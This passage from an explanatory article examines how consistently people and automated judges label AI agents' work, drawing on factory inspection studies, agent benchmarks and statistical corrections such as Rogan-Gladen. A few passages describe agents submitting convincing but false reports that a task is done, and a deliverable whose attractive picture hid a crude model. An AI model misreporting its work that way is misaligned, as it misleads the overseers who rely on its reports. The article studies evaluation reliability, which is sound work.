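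Their five inspectors are hypothetical and range from experts to novices. In the scenario with moderate error rates, individual inspectors reject between 6% and 30% of good garments and pass between 5.5% and 44.5% of defective ones. Putting these rates into their formulas gives the following results for a single garment:

| Who decides | Good garments rejected | Defective garments passed |
|---|---|---|
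| The most accurate inspector alone | 8.5% | 5.5% |
| Majority of the three most accurate | 4.6% | 2.8% |
| Majority of all five | 4.3% | 6.7% |
| Reject if any of the five rejects | 66% | 0.02% |

Adding the two weakest inspectors, both novices, to the three best more than doubles the share of defective garments that pass, because the novices miss over 40% of defects and every vote counts equally. All five together do only slightly better than the best inspector alone.

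For whole lots, Maisano and colleagues find that majority voting gives nearly the same results as error-free inspection unless error rates are very high. The strict rule is far too severe unless errors are rare. At the moderate error rates, if the inspectors reach a combined verdict on each garment and then count the rejects, the company would accept a defect-free lot 99.5% of the time under majority voting but only 26% of the time under the strict rule.

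Coming close to error-free inspection is a fairly low standard in this example. Even perfect inspectors would accept a lot with five defective garments out of fifteen 76% of the time, because they inspect only three garments and tolerate one defect. With majority voting, the acceptance rate is 75%. Inspecting more garments would keep out more bad lots than adding inspectors would. Maisano and colleagues also assume that errors are independent, and they acknowledge that inspectors who tend to misjudge the same type of flaw would violate this assumption.

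They find that, on average, it makes little difference whether the inspectors first combine their verdicts on each garment or first decide separately about the lot. But the choice can reverse the outcome for a particular lot. Franceschini and colleagues applied six ways of combining verdicts to seven real lots at the haute-couture firm, and all six gave the same answer for only one lot. They selected these lots to illustrate the problem, so the result doesn't show how often such conflicts occur.

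In one lot, five inspectors each judged the same three garments, and the rule again allowed one defective garment. Three inspectors each rejected a different garment, and the other two rejected all three.

| | Garment 1 | Garment 2 | Garment 3 | Inspector's decision on the lot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspector 1 | pass | pass | fail | accept |
| Inspector 2 | pass | fail | pass | accept |
| Inspector 3 | fail | pass | pass | accept |
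| Inspector 4 | fail | fail | fail | reject |
| Inspector 5 | fail | fail | fail | reject |
| Majority | fail | fail | fail | accept or reject |

Five inspectors each judge the same three garments, and majority voting on their fifteen verdicts gives different results depending on whether they vote on the lot or on each garment. Three of the five would accept the lot, so a vote on the lot accepts it. But each garment also has three votes against it, so voting on each garment finds all three defective, and the firm has to reject the lot. With an even number of inspectors, a vote can also end in a tie.

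Franceschini and colleagues suggest calculating Gwet's AC1 index before combining verdicts, and investigating the disagreement if it is below 0.4. AC1 is 0.74 for the lot on which all six methods agree and −0.15 for the one in the table. With only three to five garments per lot, the index is too imprecise to be more than a rough warning. Their advice to bring in new inspectors for such lots, or have the original ones re-examine the disputed garments together, is more useful. In a joint inspection, someone who has found an open seam can show it to the others, who would have outvoted them if they had all voted separately.

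## How consistently people judge the work of AI agents

An AI agent is a program, built on a language model, that carries out a task in many steps, for example by clicking through a website or editing code. To measure how often an agent succeeds, researchers usually need a person to judge its work, and they call this judgment a label. The person may judge whether the agent completed its task, whether a software project's maintainers would accept its code change, or whether its work is as good as a professional's.

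### Did the agent complete its task?

*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) collected 1,302 runs in which agents built on four language models attempted tasks on websites. In one task, the agent had to find a Google Pixel phone in an online marketplace and post an offer as a comment. Six experts who research such agents reviewed the screenshots, the actions and the agent's stated reasoning. They recorded whether the agent had reached its goal, whether it had done anything with possible side effects, and whether it had got stuck in a loop.

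A second expert labelled only the runs of one model, GPT-4o, on a set of about 100 tasks called WebArena. The two experts agreed on whether the agent had succeeded in 89.3% of these runs. Lù and colleagues give no kappa, but they report that experts counted about 42% of GPT-4o's WebArena runs as successful. At that rate, chance agreement would be about 51% and kappa about 0.78, which AIAG would call good. With so few runs, the agreement rate over many more runs could be from about 81% to 94%.

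The experts discussed their disagreements until they agreed on a label. Only one expert labeled each of the other 1,200 or so runs. If those runs were equally hard to judge, a second expert would have disagreed about whether roughly 130 of them succeeded.

Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *An Illusion of Progress*, had at least two people label each of 1,800 runs (six agents on 300 web tasks), with a third person to settle conflicts. That is enough to measure agreement between people precisely, but their main results compare people only with automated judges. Their own judge matches the human labels about 85% of the time. If two people also match 85% of the time, the judge has little room to improve, but if they match 98% of the time, most of the mismatches are the judge's mistakes.

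### Is the work as good as a professional's?

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes an OpenAI benchmark, or standard set of test tasks, drawn from 44 occupations. Professionals compared a document, spreadsheet or other product made by an AI model with one made by a human expert, without labels showing which was which. Comparisons took over an hour on average. Every model attempted each of 220 tasks three times, and three graders judged each attempt.

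A verdict counts as 1 if the grader prefers the model's work, 0 if the grader prefers the human's, and 0.5 for a tie. The agreement between two verdicts *H*₁ and *H*₂ is

$$1 - |H_1 - H_2|,$$

so opposite preferences score zero, while a tie and a preference score one half. The average over all pairs of graders was 70.8%.

That figure needs a baseline. If graders chose at random, called a tie with probability *t* and otherwise favoured each side equally often, their expected agreement would be

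$$\frac{1 + t^2}{2}.$$

Agreement expected by chance is 50% without ties and 56% if a third of verdicts are ties. On those assumptions, the experts' agreement was only about 34% to 42% of the way from chance to complete agreement. Patwardhan and colleagues consider kappa less suitable because their three scores have an order. But weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses, has existed since the 1960s and would suit such scores.

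Graders agreed most about the weakest models. Patwardhan and colleagues explain that these models' work is easier to distinguish from a professional's and that graders seldom prefer it. Two graders who both nearly always choose the professional's work will usually agree, so agreement should fall as models approach human quality.

The effect is much larger in the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of 240 freelance projects such as 3D models, animations and floor plans. Half of the projects took a professional more than 11.5 hours. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) asked judges whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least equal to the freelancer's, and took the majority of three verdicts. They report 94.4% agreement, compared with 70.8% in GDPval. However, the six agents they tested passed only 0.8% to 2.5% of projects, so judges who rejected every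 project would have agreed every time.

The published figures allow a rough estimate of kappa. If 94.4% is the share of matching pairs, the three judges disagreed on about 8.4% of the deliverables, because each split vote produces two mismatched pairs out of three. The six agents passed 1.75% of projects on average, so individual judges must have accepted between 3.4% and 4.6% of deliverables, depending on whether the successful ones got two votes or three. Kappa would then be between 0.14 and 0.36. When one judge accepted a deliverable, a second judge would have accepted it 17% to 38% of the time. These figures are approximate, partly because Mazeika and colleagues measured agreement on a subset of projects and rechecked every accepted deliverable before publishing the pass rates.

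The judges also compared two agents' deliverables with each other and could call them equal. On this harder question, they agreed 56.9% of the time and had opposite preferences 5.9% of the time. If both figures are shares of pairs, GDPval's formula would put their agreement at about 75%, close to the GDPval experts' 70.8%. The judges in the two benchmarks therefore seem about equally consistent when choosing between two comparable pieces of work.

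Mazeika and colleagues kept revising their instructions and auditing their judges until agreement on a random subset of projects reached at least 85%. This is a sensible way to train judges, but a team that stops once agreement is high enough may be stopping on a lucky result. The final agreement figure should therefore come from projects that weren't used in the revisions.

Two of the researchers judged 50 random deliverables to look for wrong rejections and found none, which puts the long-run rate of wrong rejections below 5.8% with 95% confidence. That limit is more than twice the best agent's pass rate, so the judges could still have rejected more acceptable work than they accepted. The reverse problem arises in a factory with hardly any defective parts, where a check of this size could fail to show that inspectors accept more defective parts than they reject.

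Mazeika and colleagues expected agreement to fall as agents improved. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* later reported a pass rate of 15.8% for the model Claude Fable 5 but no new agreement figure. The leaderboard from Scale Labs repeats the original 94.4%. Judges who each accepted 15.8% of the work at random would agree only 73% of the time. Agreement of 94.4% would be impressive at that pass rate, but the judges reached it when almost all the work failed.

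Judges can also differ in how strict they are. *Reliability of AI Agents*, a study of an agent that conducts job interviews, is easy to misread if you don't know who gave the ratings.

The firm's reviewers scored 2,611 interviews. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) reports that two reviewers who rated the same batches differed by 0.79 standard deviations, more than the agent's estimated improvement of 0.53 standard deviations between March and August 2026. The raw scores showed only part of that improvement because the reviewers changed.

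A rater's strictness matters less when the same person rates both sides of a comparison. In *A bilingual AI audiologist built through rubric-guided closed-loop engineering outperforms human audiologists* (2026), four raters scored simulated consultations by an AI system and by people. The reliability of a single rater was only moderate, with an intraclass correlation of 0.57, which is too low to grade a single consultation. The scores could still show which group did better, since all four raters gave the AI higher average scores, and the AI scored higher in 107 of the 115 cases in which one rater scored both consultations.

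### Would maintainers accept the code?

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of real problems from open-source software projects. It uses automated tests to check whether an agent's patch, or code change, works. For *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the research organisation METR asked four maintainers from three of these projects to review 296 AI-written patches. Even after adjusting for the maintainers' inconsistency, METR found that about half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been accepted into the software.

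For that adjustment, METR mixed in 47 patches that people had written and the projects had already accepted. The maintainers didn't know which these were, and they accepted only 68% of them. With so few patches, the long-run figure could be from about 53% to 81%, and METR's published intervals don't include this uncertainty. Many of the rejected patches were probably borderline, since the maintainers rated the 47 patches, on average, as 90% of the way to being acceptable.

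The 68% isn't a clean measure of repeatability or reproducibility. The maintainers lacked their usual automated checks and were reviewing old code, perhaps by newer standards, which could have made them reject more patches. But they may have recognised some patches and remembered that the project had accepted them. METR also resubmitted only accepted patches, as if a factory had reinspected only the parts that had passed, so the result doesn't show how often maintainers would now accept a patch they had once rejected.

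Two of the maintainers worked on scikit-learn, but METR divided its patches between them at random. If both had judged even a few dozen of the same patches, their results would have shown how often they agreed. METR did check whether maintainers became stricter or more lenient as they saw more solutions to the same problem, and found no sign of either.

### The same judge twice

All these studies compare different people's judgments, or a new decision with an old one. Shvets (2026) observes in *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* that research on labelling usually does this and seldom tests whether one reader can reproduce their own reading. The few studies that had someone judge the same item more than once are small, and most concern single answers or images rather than an agent's work on a long task.

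In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people chose the better of two AI answers, then chose again three days later. In *From Days to Minutes* (2026), six clinicians graded the urgency of readings from patients at home, as a comparison for an AI agent that does the same job. Each clinician later regraded 20 of their own cases. In *Investigating Disability Representations in Text-to-Image Models* (2026), three people judged AI-generated images, with three repeated items each.

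| Study | Repeated judgments | Same verdict | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* | 75 | 68% | 56% to 78% |
| *From Days to Minutes* | 120 | 76% | 67% to 83% |
| *Investigating Disability Representations in Text-to-Image Models* | 9 | 89% | 52% to 99.7% |

The intervals treat all judgments as independent, so they are probably a little too narrow. The last row has only nine repeats, which is too few to establish much.

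People changed their minds most often when they had only a slight preference. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants first called 29 answers slightly better and preferred 17 of them (59%) again, too few to rule out chance. On the other 46 comparisons, they chose the same side 34 times (74%). The researchers then tested their models only on the strong preferences, which makes the labels more reliable but leaves out the gray zone.

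The clinicians varied widely in how often they repeated their own earlier grades. One did so on 19 of 20 cases and another on only 11. Pairs of clinicians agreed with each other on 59.7% of cases on average, 16 percentage points below the clinicians' average agreement with themselves. As with inspectors, such a gap suggests different standards, though it may be wider because clinicians remembered their earlier grades.

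*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) comes closest to the hidden repeats of a factory study. People rated how similar two AI responses were, and after a long delay they rated some pairs again with the responses in reverse order. The raters were highly consistent with themselves but agreed much less with each other. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa that can handle ordered ratings, was 0.61 between raters for similarity of form and 0.33 for similarity of meaning. The study also included pairs of identical responses, which have a known right answer.

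Reversing the order is especially useful when people choose between two answers. Someone who always picks the left-hand answer looks perfectly consistent if the order stays the same, but contradicts themselves every time it is reversed. This matters for *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025), which proposes checking paid annotators by their self-consistency. In its comparisons, this often worked better than checking them against experts, particularly when preferences were nearly evenly split. In such cases, a careful annotator may well disagree with the expert.

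Very high self-agreement can also be suspicious. An expert divided three Sumerian myths into segments and labelled them, then repeated the task months later, and Shvets compared the results with those of language models that did the same. The expert put the boundaries in much the same places but often changed the labels. Shvets suggests that if supposedly human labels are as stable as the boundaries, they may have come from a model. In the earlier *LLM Teacher-Student Framework for Text Classification With No Manually Annotated Data* (2024), a person who relabelled news articles without seeing their first labels had an alpha of about 0.80 with themselves, while GPT-4o had 0.93.

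### What an attribute agreement study would have required

The table compares the main studies of agents' work with the requirements of a factory study.

| Study | Items behind the agreement figure | Hidden repeats | Check against a reference | Interval for agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lù and colleagues | one model's runs on about 100 web tasks | no | discussion of disputed runs | no |
| Patwardhan and colleagues | several models' work on 208 tasks | no | no | yes |
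| Mazeika and colleagues | a random subset of 240 projects | no | recheck of all passes and 50 random deliverables | no |
| METR | 47 accepted patches from three software projects | no | earlier decisions to accept | no |

None of the four gave a judge the same item twice, so they can't show whether disagreement arises because individual judges are inconsistent or because different judges apply different standards. Repeats would have added little work. In GDPval, grading each model took 1,980 comparisons (220 tasks, three attempts and three graders), so 50 repeats would have added 2.5%.

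The population is harder to define, because it includes the agents as well as the tasks. A factory can use an agreement study as long as its process stays roughly the same, but a new model may produce work that is much harder to judge than its predecessor's. Agreement figures for agents therefore go out of date quickly, and a benchmark's organisers would need to remeasure agreement whenever pass rates change substantially.

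The tasks are also easier to judge than much professional work. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) points out that the tasks in GDPval and the Remote Labor Index are well defined and largely self-contained. Judges would probably agree less about work in an ordinary office, where a client may not know exactly what they want.

### Where the comparison with parts breaks down

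Unlike a factory part or a carcass, an agent's saved output doesn't wear out or spoil, so a judge can see exactly the same report or recording a year later. But a grader who has spent an hour on a report will probably remember it far better than an IBM inspector remembers one of 990 microchips, so researchers would have to wait longer between trials.

Judges are also more likely to overlook something in a long output. One project in the Remote Labor Index required the agent to redesign a bathroom and deliver realistic pictures of it. The Center for AI Safety found that GPT-5.5's attractive picture came from an image generator, while the 3D model that should have produced it was crude and misshapen. A judge who looked only at the picture could easily have accepted the work. Two judges with the same standards may disagree about such a project because only one of them opened the 3D model.

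The instructions given to judges also affect agreement. Mazeika and colleagues asked judges to spend no more than 20 minutes on each verdict and told them to stop as soon as they found a flaw that made the work unusable. Stopping early saves time when most work is bad, but a judge has to check all of a good piece of work before accepting it, so the time limit is more likely to cause mistakes as agents improve. Two judges can also reject the same work for unrelated reasons and still be counted as agreeing. METR's maintainers had to give a reason for each rejection, such as a bug or poor style, which makes it possible to check whether judges agree on the problem as well as the verdict.

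Many tasks have several good solutions, whereas a part has one set of limits. Lù and colleagues found that the automatic rules web benchmarks normally use rejected 44% of the runs that their experts considered successful. A rule might, for example, reject a suitable phone that the rule's author hadn't thought of. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* describes the same problem in software benchmarks, where tests written for one change may reject other valid solutions. People can recognise an unexpected solution, but they have to decide for themselves whether it is good enough, which gives them more to disagree about.

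Unclear instructions also cause disagreement. In GDPval, graders considered 89% of the tasks well specified and 8% underspecified. Suppose a client asks for flats that cost between $1,500 and $2,500, and the agent filters for $2,000 to $2,500. Every flat in the results meets the request, but some suitable ones are missing. Xue and colleagues told their automated judge to count this as a failure, and to count a search that correctly finds nothing as a success. Without such rules, two people could reasonably give opposite verdicts.

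Researchers often remove doubtful cases. Xue and colleagues filtered out ambiguous tasks before they tested any agents. *OSReward* (2026), a benchmark for judging agents that operate a computer, used three independent annotators per run and about 800 hours of human work, and discarded runs with remaining quality problems instead of forcing a label. This is reasonable for building a clean set of labels to test automated judges. But it raises agreement in the same way as leaving borderline parts out of a factory study, and people who use agents will still give them ambiguous tasks.

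### Disagreement as information

Judges sometimes disagree because they have different ideas of what a good response is. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three mental health experts rated AI responses to people seeking help. Inter-rater reliability was poor on every scale. It was worst on whether the AI kept to proper boundaries and gave suitable disclaimers, with an intraclass correlation of 0.09 and an alpha of −0.20, which means less agreement than expected by chance. When one expert gave a high score, the others tended to give low ones. The researchers traced this to the experts' different clinical principles about what an AI should do.

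More training would be the wrong remedy if each expert is correctly applying a defensible principle. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) argues that researchers should call this "variation" rather than "disagreement", which implies that the views can't all be right. On this view, a majority vote discards useful information. If two experts find a response helpful and the third finds it dangerous, a single label of "acceptable" hides a concern that a developer would want to know about.

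Annotators often disagree in the data that companies use to train models on human preferences. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) examined 10,000 pairs of AI responses and found that annotators preferred different responses in about 39% of them. That figure excludes pairs where every annotator had only a slight preference or none.

Keeping all this variation means keeping some noise. Someone who prefers one answer on Monday and the other on Thursday may not have a settled preference to preserve. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) therefore proposes using annotators' inconsistency to test whether their stated preferences are valid.

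Having people judge the same work twice can roughly separate each person's inconsistency from lasting differences between people. In *From Days to Minutes*, two clinicians disagreed on about 40% of cases, and clinicians disagreed with their own earlier grades on about 24%. Taken at face value, these figures suggest that about three fifths of the disagreement between clinicians came from inconsistency and two fifths from lasting differences. The estimate is rough because each clinician regraded only 20 cases and may have remembered some of them.

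When judges keep disagreeing on repeated judgments, the cause can still be a mistake rather than a difference of values. The people at IBM who mistakenly judged solder drops by diameter instead of volume would probably have repeated their verdicts. Researchers have to ask judges for their reasons to tell mistakes from differences of values. James likewise recommends analysing the patterns in disagreements as well as counting them.

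Even when judges disagree because their values differ, researchers who publish a single pass rate for a benchmark have to choose one standard. Mazeika and colleagues chose one by telling judges to think like a reasonable client instead of following their own taste. The mental health researchers could report each expert's scores separately, but they would first need to have the experts score some of the same responses again. If each expert's scores stayed the same, the separate results would reflect three real standards. If the scores changed, part of the apparent disagreement would be noise, which averaging several ratings from each expert would reduce.

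## How inconsistent labels distort agent scores

An agent's pass rate is the share of its outputs that labellers passed. Labellers pass some bad outputs and fail some good ones, and these errors rarely cancel out. The same labellers can make a weak agent look better than it is and a strong one look worse.

### From true success to pass rate

Let *θ* be the agent's true success rate, *a* the labellers' false acceptance rate and *r* their false rejection rate. Labellers pass a share 1 − *r* of the good outputs and a share *a* of the bad ones, so the observed pass rate is

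$$p = \theta(1-r) + (1-\theta)a = a + (1-a-r)\,\theta.$$

Suppose labellers pass 90% of good outputs and 20% of bad ones. An agent that succeeds on 60% of its tasks then gets a pass rate of 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 62%, and one that succeeds on 50% gets 55%. The ten-point gap between them shrinks to seven points. The gap between any two agents is multiplied by the same factor, 1 − *a* − *r* = 0.7, which is Youden's *J*.

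Smaller gaps take more data to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, a team would need about 385 outputs per agent with perfect labels and about 775 with these labels.

The pass rate is correct only if the true success rate equals *a*/(*a* + *r*), which is 67% here. Agents below that rate score too high because false acceptances outnumber false rejections, so an agent that succeeds on 10% of tasks gets a pass rate of 27%. The error reverses above 67%, and an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks gets only 83%.

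Even rare false acceptances matter when an agent nearly always fails. The best agent in the first Remote Labor Index results passed 2.5% of its projects. If judges had accepted 1% of bad work and rejected 10% of good work, its true rate would have been 1.7%. This is a good reason to recheck every accepted project, as the organisers did.

All this assumes labellers make errors at the same rates for both agents. If the weaker agent writes more convincing reports, labellers might pass 35% of its bad outputs instead of 20%. Its pass rate would then be 62.5%, slightly above the better agent's 62%.

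### Undoing the error

Anyone who knows the two error rates can solve the formula for the true rate:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{p - a}{1 - a - r}.$$

For the better agent, this gives (0.62 − 0.20)/0.70 = 60%. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), because the share of people who test positive for a disease is a bad estimate of the share who have it. The correction fails when *a* + *r* = 1, because labellers then pass good and bad outputs equally often, so their labels contain no information about which outputs are good.

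In practice the error rates are estimates too. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) applies the correction to HIV tests of 225 pregnant participants in East Africa, of whom 12, or 5.3%, tested positive. Another study had found that the test detected 94.1% of infections and gave a negative result for 96.9% of uninfected people. The corrected prevalence is 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points.

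Most of that uncertainty comes from the 96.9%, which was estimated from 32 uninfected people, one of whom tested positive. If two had tested positive, the corrected prevalence would have been below zero. Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020) warn in *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies* that the correction often gives negative estimates, and that treating the error rates as known makes the results look too certain.

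If *n* outputs have labels, and the team estimated the error rates from *m*₁ good and *m*₀ bad outputs, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

$$\frac{1}{(1-a-r)^2}\left[\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{\theta^2\, r(1-r)}{m_1} + \frac{(1-\theta)^2\, a(1-a)}{m_0}\right].$$

The table applies this to the agent with a true success rate of 60%.

| Estimate | Result | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected, 1,000 outputs | 62% | ±3.0 points |
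| Corrected, error rates known exactly | 60% | ±4.3 points |
| Corrected, error rates estimated from 100 good and 100 bad outputs | 60% | ±8.0 points |
| The same, with unlimited labelled outputs | 60% | ±6.7 points |

The narrow interval in the top row is misleading because it is centred on the wrong value. The bottom row shows that labelling more outputs can't make up for a small check of the labellers.

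The correction restores the size of a gap between two agents but doesn't make it easier to detect, because the margin of error grows in about the same proportion. With 1,000 outputs from each agent, the uncorrected gap is 7 points with a margin of 4.3, and the corrected gap is 10 points with a margin of 6.3.

### How well can a correct judge match the labels?

Many researchers use a language model as an automated judge and check it by counting how often it matches human labels. Suppose a labeller errs independently on 10% of outputs. Two labels from that person on the same output match with probability

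$$0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.82.$$

Because 10% of these labels are wrong, a judge that is always right matches only 90% of them. A researcher who required 95% agreement would therefore reject that judge.

Researchers often compare a judge's agreement with people to the agreement between two people. This benchmark is useful, but a judge can exceed it. Two labellers who each err 10% of the time agree with each other on 82% of outputs, while a perfect judge agrees with either of them on 90%. If the judge errs independently on a share *j* of outputs, it matches a labeller with probability 0.9 − 0.8*j*. A judge that matches people as often as they match each other is therefore about as accurate as one person.

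*EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark of undesirable behaviour in AI models, reports that its judge matched people in 86.7% of 180 comparisons, while people matched each other in 88.9% of 90. If all errors are independent and equally common in both directions, people err about 6% of the time and the judge about 8%, and a perfect judge would match people about 94% of the time. The samples are too small to show that the judge is less accurate than people.

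A judge's agreement with very inconsistent labellers is weak evidence that the judge is accurate. In *Beyond Social Pressure* (2026), which tests whether models abandon correct positions under pressure, kappa was 0.395 between two people and 0.405 to 0.469 between people and the judge. The researchers conclude that most of the error comes from ambiguous cases rather than a systematic fault in the judge. This is plausible because most disagreements were between neighbouring categories. But the comparison uses only 30 items, so each kappa could easily be off by 0.3.

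The comparison is also unfair if the judge is compared with the average of several people's scores, while each person is compared with one other person. *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026) found that its judge agreed better with the average of three ratings than individual raters agreed with each other, and attributes this to averaging, which reduces individual noise. With pass/fail labels, if three raters each make independent errors 10% of the time, their majority label is wrong 2.8% of the time. A judge that is always correct would then agree with the majority label 97.2% of the time, compared with 90% for a single rater's label.

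A judge's agreement score can depend on who did the labelling. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), three judges matched one annotator on 90% to 95% of claims and another on 80% to 90%. The annotators labelled different samples, so the claims may explain part of the difference. The annotators' standards seem to explain another part, because one judge flagged as overstated 12 claims that the second annotator accepted.

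### When the judge copies the labellers' mistakes

Independent errors limit how high any judge can score. Shared errors are worse because they can put a bad judge ahead of a good one.

In a hypothetical set of 100 outputs, 50 are good, 35 are plainly bad, and 15 are bad but come with a convincing report that the task is done. The labellers believe the reports and pass those 15, but label everything else correctly. A perfect judge matches 85% of their labels. A second judge believes the same reports and also flips its verdict on a random 5% of all outputs. It matches 95% of the labels but is right about only 81.5% of the outputs on average. A researcher who picked the judge with the higher agreement would pick the less accurate one.

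Language models and people may well be swayed by the same things. *JABER* (2026) lists response length and presentation order among the known influences on automated judges. Its method for checking labels therefore considers two explanations for agreement, that the label is right or that people and judges share a bias, and updates the probability of each as new judgments arrive. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) shows a related danger, that adjusting a system's stated confidence to match annotators can make that confidence fit the true labels less well.

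Adding more judges may not help. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten AI judges. By the usual formula for correlated measurements, the ten are worth only

$$\frac{10}{1 + 9 \times 0.21} \approx 3.5$$

independent judges. In up to 28% of their comparisons, one system looked significantly better only if they ignored the shared errors. They recommend estimating each judge's accuracy, and the mistakes that judges share, from a small set of trusted examples.

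### Which errors hidden repeats reveal

Hidden repeats do not show how often labellers are wrong. If the label on a particular output is wrong with probability *u*, two independent labels on it match with probability

$$1 - 2u(1-u).$$

This is 100% both for an output that the labeller always gets right and for one that the labeller always gets wrong. Very different groups of labels can therefore have the same self-agreement:

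| Labeller's errors | Self-agreement | Wrong labels | Labels a perfect judge would match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of error on every output | 82% | 10% | 90% |
| Coin toss on 36% of outputs, otherwise right | 82% | 18% | 82% |
| Coin toss on 36%, always wrong on 15%, otherwise right | 82% | 33% | 67% |
| Always wrong on 15%, otherwise right | 100% | 15% | 85% |

The top row is the best case. With self-agreement of 82%, at least 10% of labels must be wrong, and there could be far more. In general, if *S* is the self-agreement, a perfect judge can match at most

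$$\frac{1 + \sqrt{2S - 1}}{2}$$

of the labels. Labellers who remember their earlier verdicts raise *S*, which makes this limit look higher than it is.

Having a labeller judge the same output twice reveals lapses of attention and indecision on borderline outputs. As in a factory, differences in strictness show up only when different labellers judge the same outputs. A mistake that every labeller makes shows up only when their labels are compared with those of better-informed experts, or when they judge outputs with a known answer. For example, a team could break one formula in a working spreadsheet and mix it in with the other outputs.

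Repeating pass/fail judgments is worthwhile even when ratings seem stable. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, every repeated rating on the five-point scale was within one point of the original. But if a benchmark counted 4 and 5 as a pass, a change from 4 to 3 would turn a pass into a fail.

*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) warns that when several ratings are defensible, making each person choose one and merging the choices into a single "gold" label can mislead researchers about which LLM judge is best.

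### Correcting an automated judge with a few human labels

Several recent methods combine a judge's verdicts on all outputs with human labels on a small subset, called the calibration set. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies the Rogan-Gladen correction, using the calibration set to estimate the judge's error rates. In one of its examples, about 200 human labels are enough for an interval less than 0.1 wide, but the corrected success rate there is zero, so the interval can't extend downwards. For the agent with a 60% success rate, 200 labels would give an interval about 0.13 wide, even with unlimited outputs.

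Prediction-powered inference is an alternative that subtracts the judge's average leniency from its pass rate instead of using its error rates. Suppose a judge passes 70% of all outputs. In a calibration set of 100, it passes 68 and people pass 60, so it is eight points too lenient and the corrected estimate is 62%. A tuned version of the method gives the judge's labels less weight when they are less informative.

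In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested both approaches on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between two models' answers. They gave the methods 10% of the human votes and had two AI judges assess all the answers. The Rogan-Gladen intervals were 0.76 to 0.96 wide, which is nearly useless for a rate between 0 and 1. The tuned intervals were 0.27 to 0.30 wide. But the 41 to 49 human votes in each calibration set would alone give intervals roughly 0.23 to 0.26 wide, so the judges seem to have added nothing.

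In *No Free Lunch*, Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) explain how this can happen. With few human labels, the tuned method can do worse than those labels alone, because it also has to estimate how much weight to give the judge. For normally distributed data, it helps only if the correlation between judge and human labels is above 1/√(*n* − 2), or about 0.14 with 50 labels. In half of Chen and colleagues' combinations of judge and models, the judge's *J* was only 0.14.

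A model judge can look accurate and still save no human labeling. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) had eight models judge each other's answers to exam questions. Calibrating the judge would have taken fewer human labels than checking a random sample of answers in only 6 of 56 pairings, and in none on a second set of questions that included images. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, but using it would have required four times as many human labels. GPT-5.5 answered about 81% of the questions correctly, so a judge that approved every answer would have scored almost as well.

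### What these methods assume

Lee and colleagues' version works even if the share of good outputs differs between the calibration set and the rest, as long as the judge's error rates are the same in both. Prediction-powered inference doesn't need constant error rates, but the calibration set normally has to be a random sample of the outputs under evaluation. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most such methods also assume that earlier results don't influence which items people label next, and presents a method for rankings that avoids this assumption.

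Error rates can change when the judge moves to new material. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used an AI judge to decide whether pairs of peer-review comments made similar points. The researchers estimated the judge's error rates from 164 pairs and used them to apply the Rogan-Gladen correction to 65,704 pairs. None of the 164 pairs had two human-written comments, so the researchers had to assume that the same rates held for such pairs. They acknowledge that they did not test this assumption.

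When this assumption fails, it distorts comparisons between models most. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, on biology questions with known answers. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but one judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. The Rogan-Gladen correction with a single set of error rates put it 33 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. The judge's *J* was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's. Estimating the error rates separately for each model removed the false confidence but gave an interval more than 100 points wide. Tuned prediction-powered inference correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead at about 15 points.

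Fiedler recommends reporting *J* for each model and the difference between them. A shared correction can mislead even when that difference is small. On mathematics questions, it also produced a clear winner, although the two models were practically tied and the difference in *J* was compatible with zero. *Skewed Score* (2025) offers a statistical model for checking whether graders favour particular models and how much individual graders differ.

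Most of these methods also treat the human label as the truth. Lee and colleagues assume that people don't disagree or that a fixed procedure settles their disagreements. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether a model's failure rate is below a safety limit, assumes that each output has one fixed, correct label. If the labellers pass 20% of bad outputs and reject 10% of good ones, a perfect correction of the judge only recovers the labellers' own pass rate, which is 62% for the better agent. In the example with convincing reports, that rate would be 65% for an agent that succeeds half the time.

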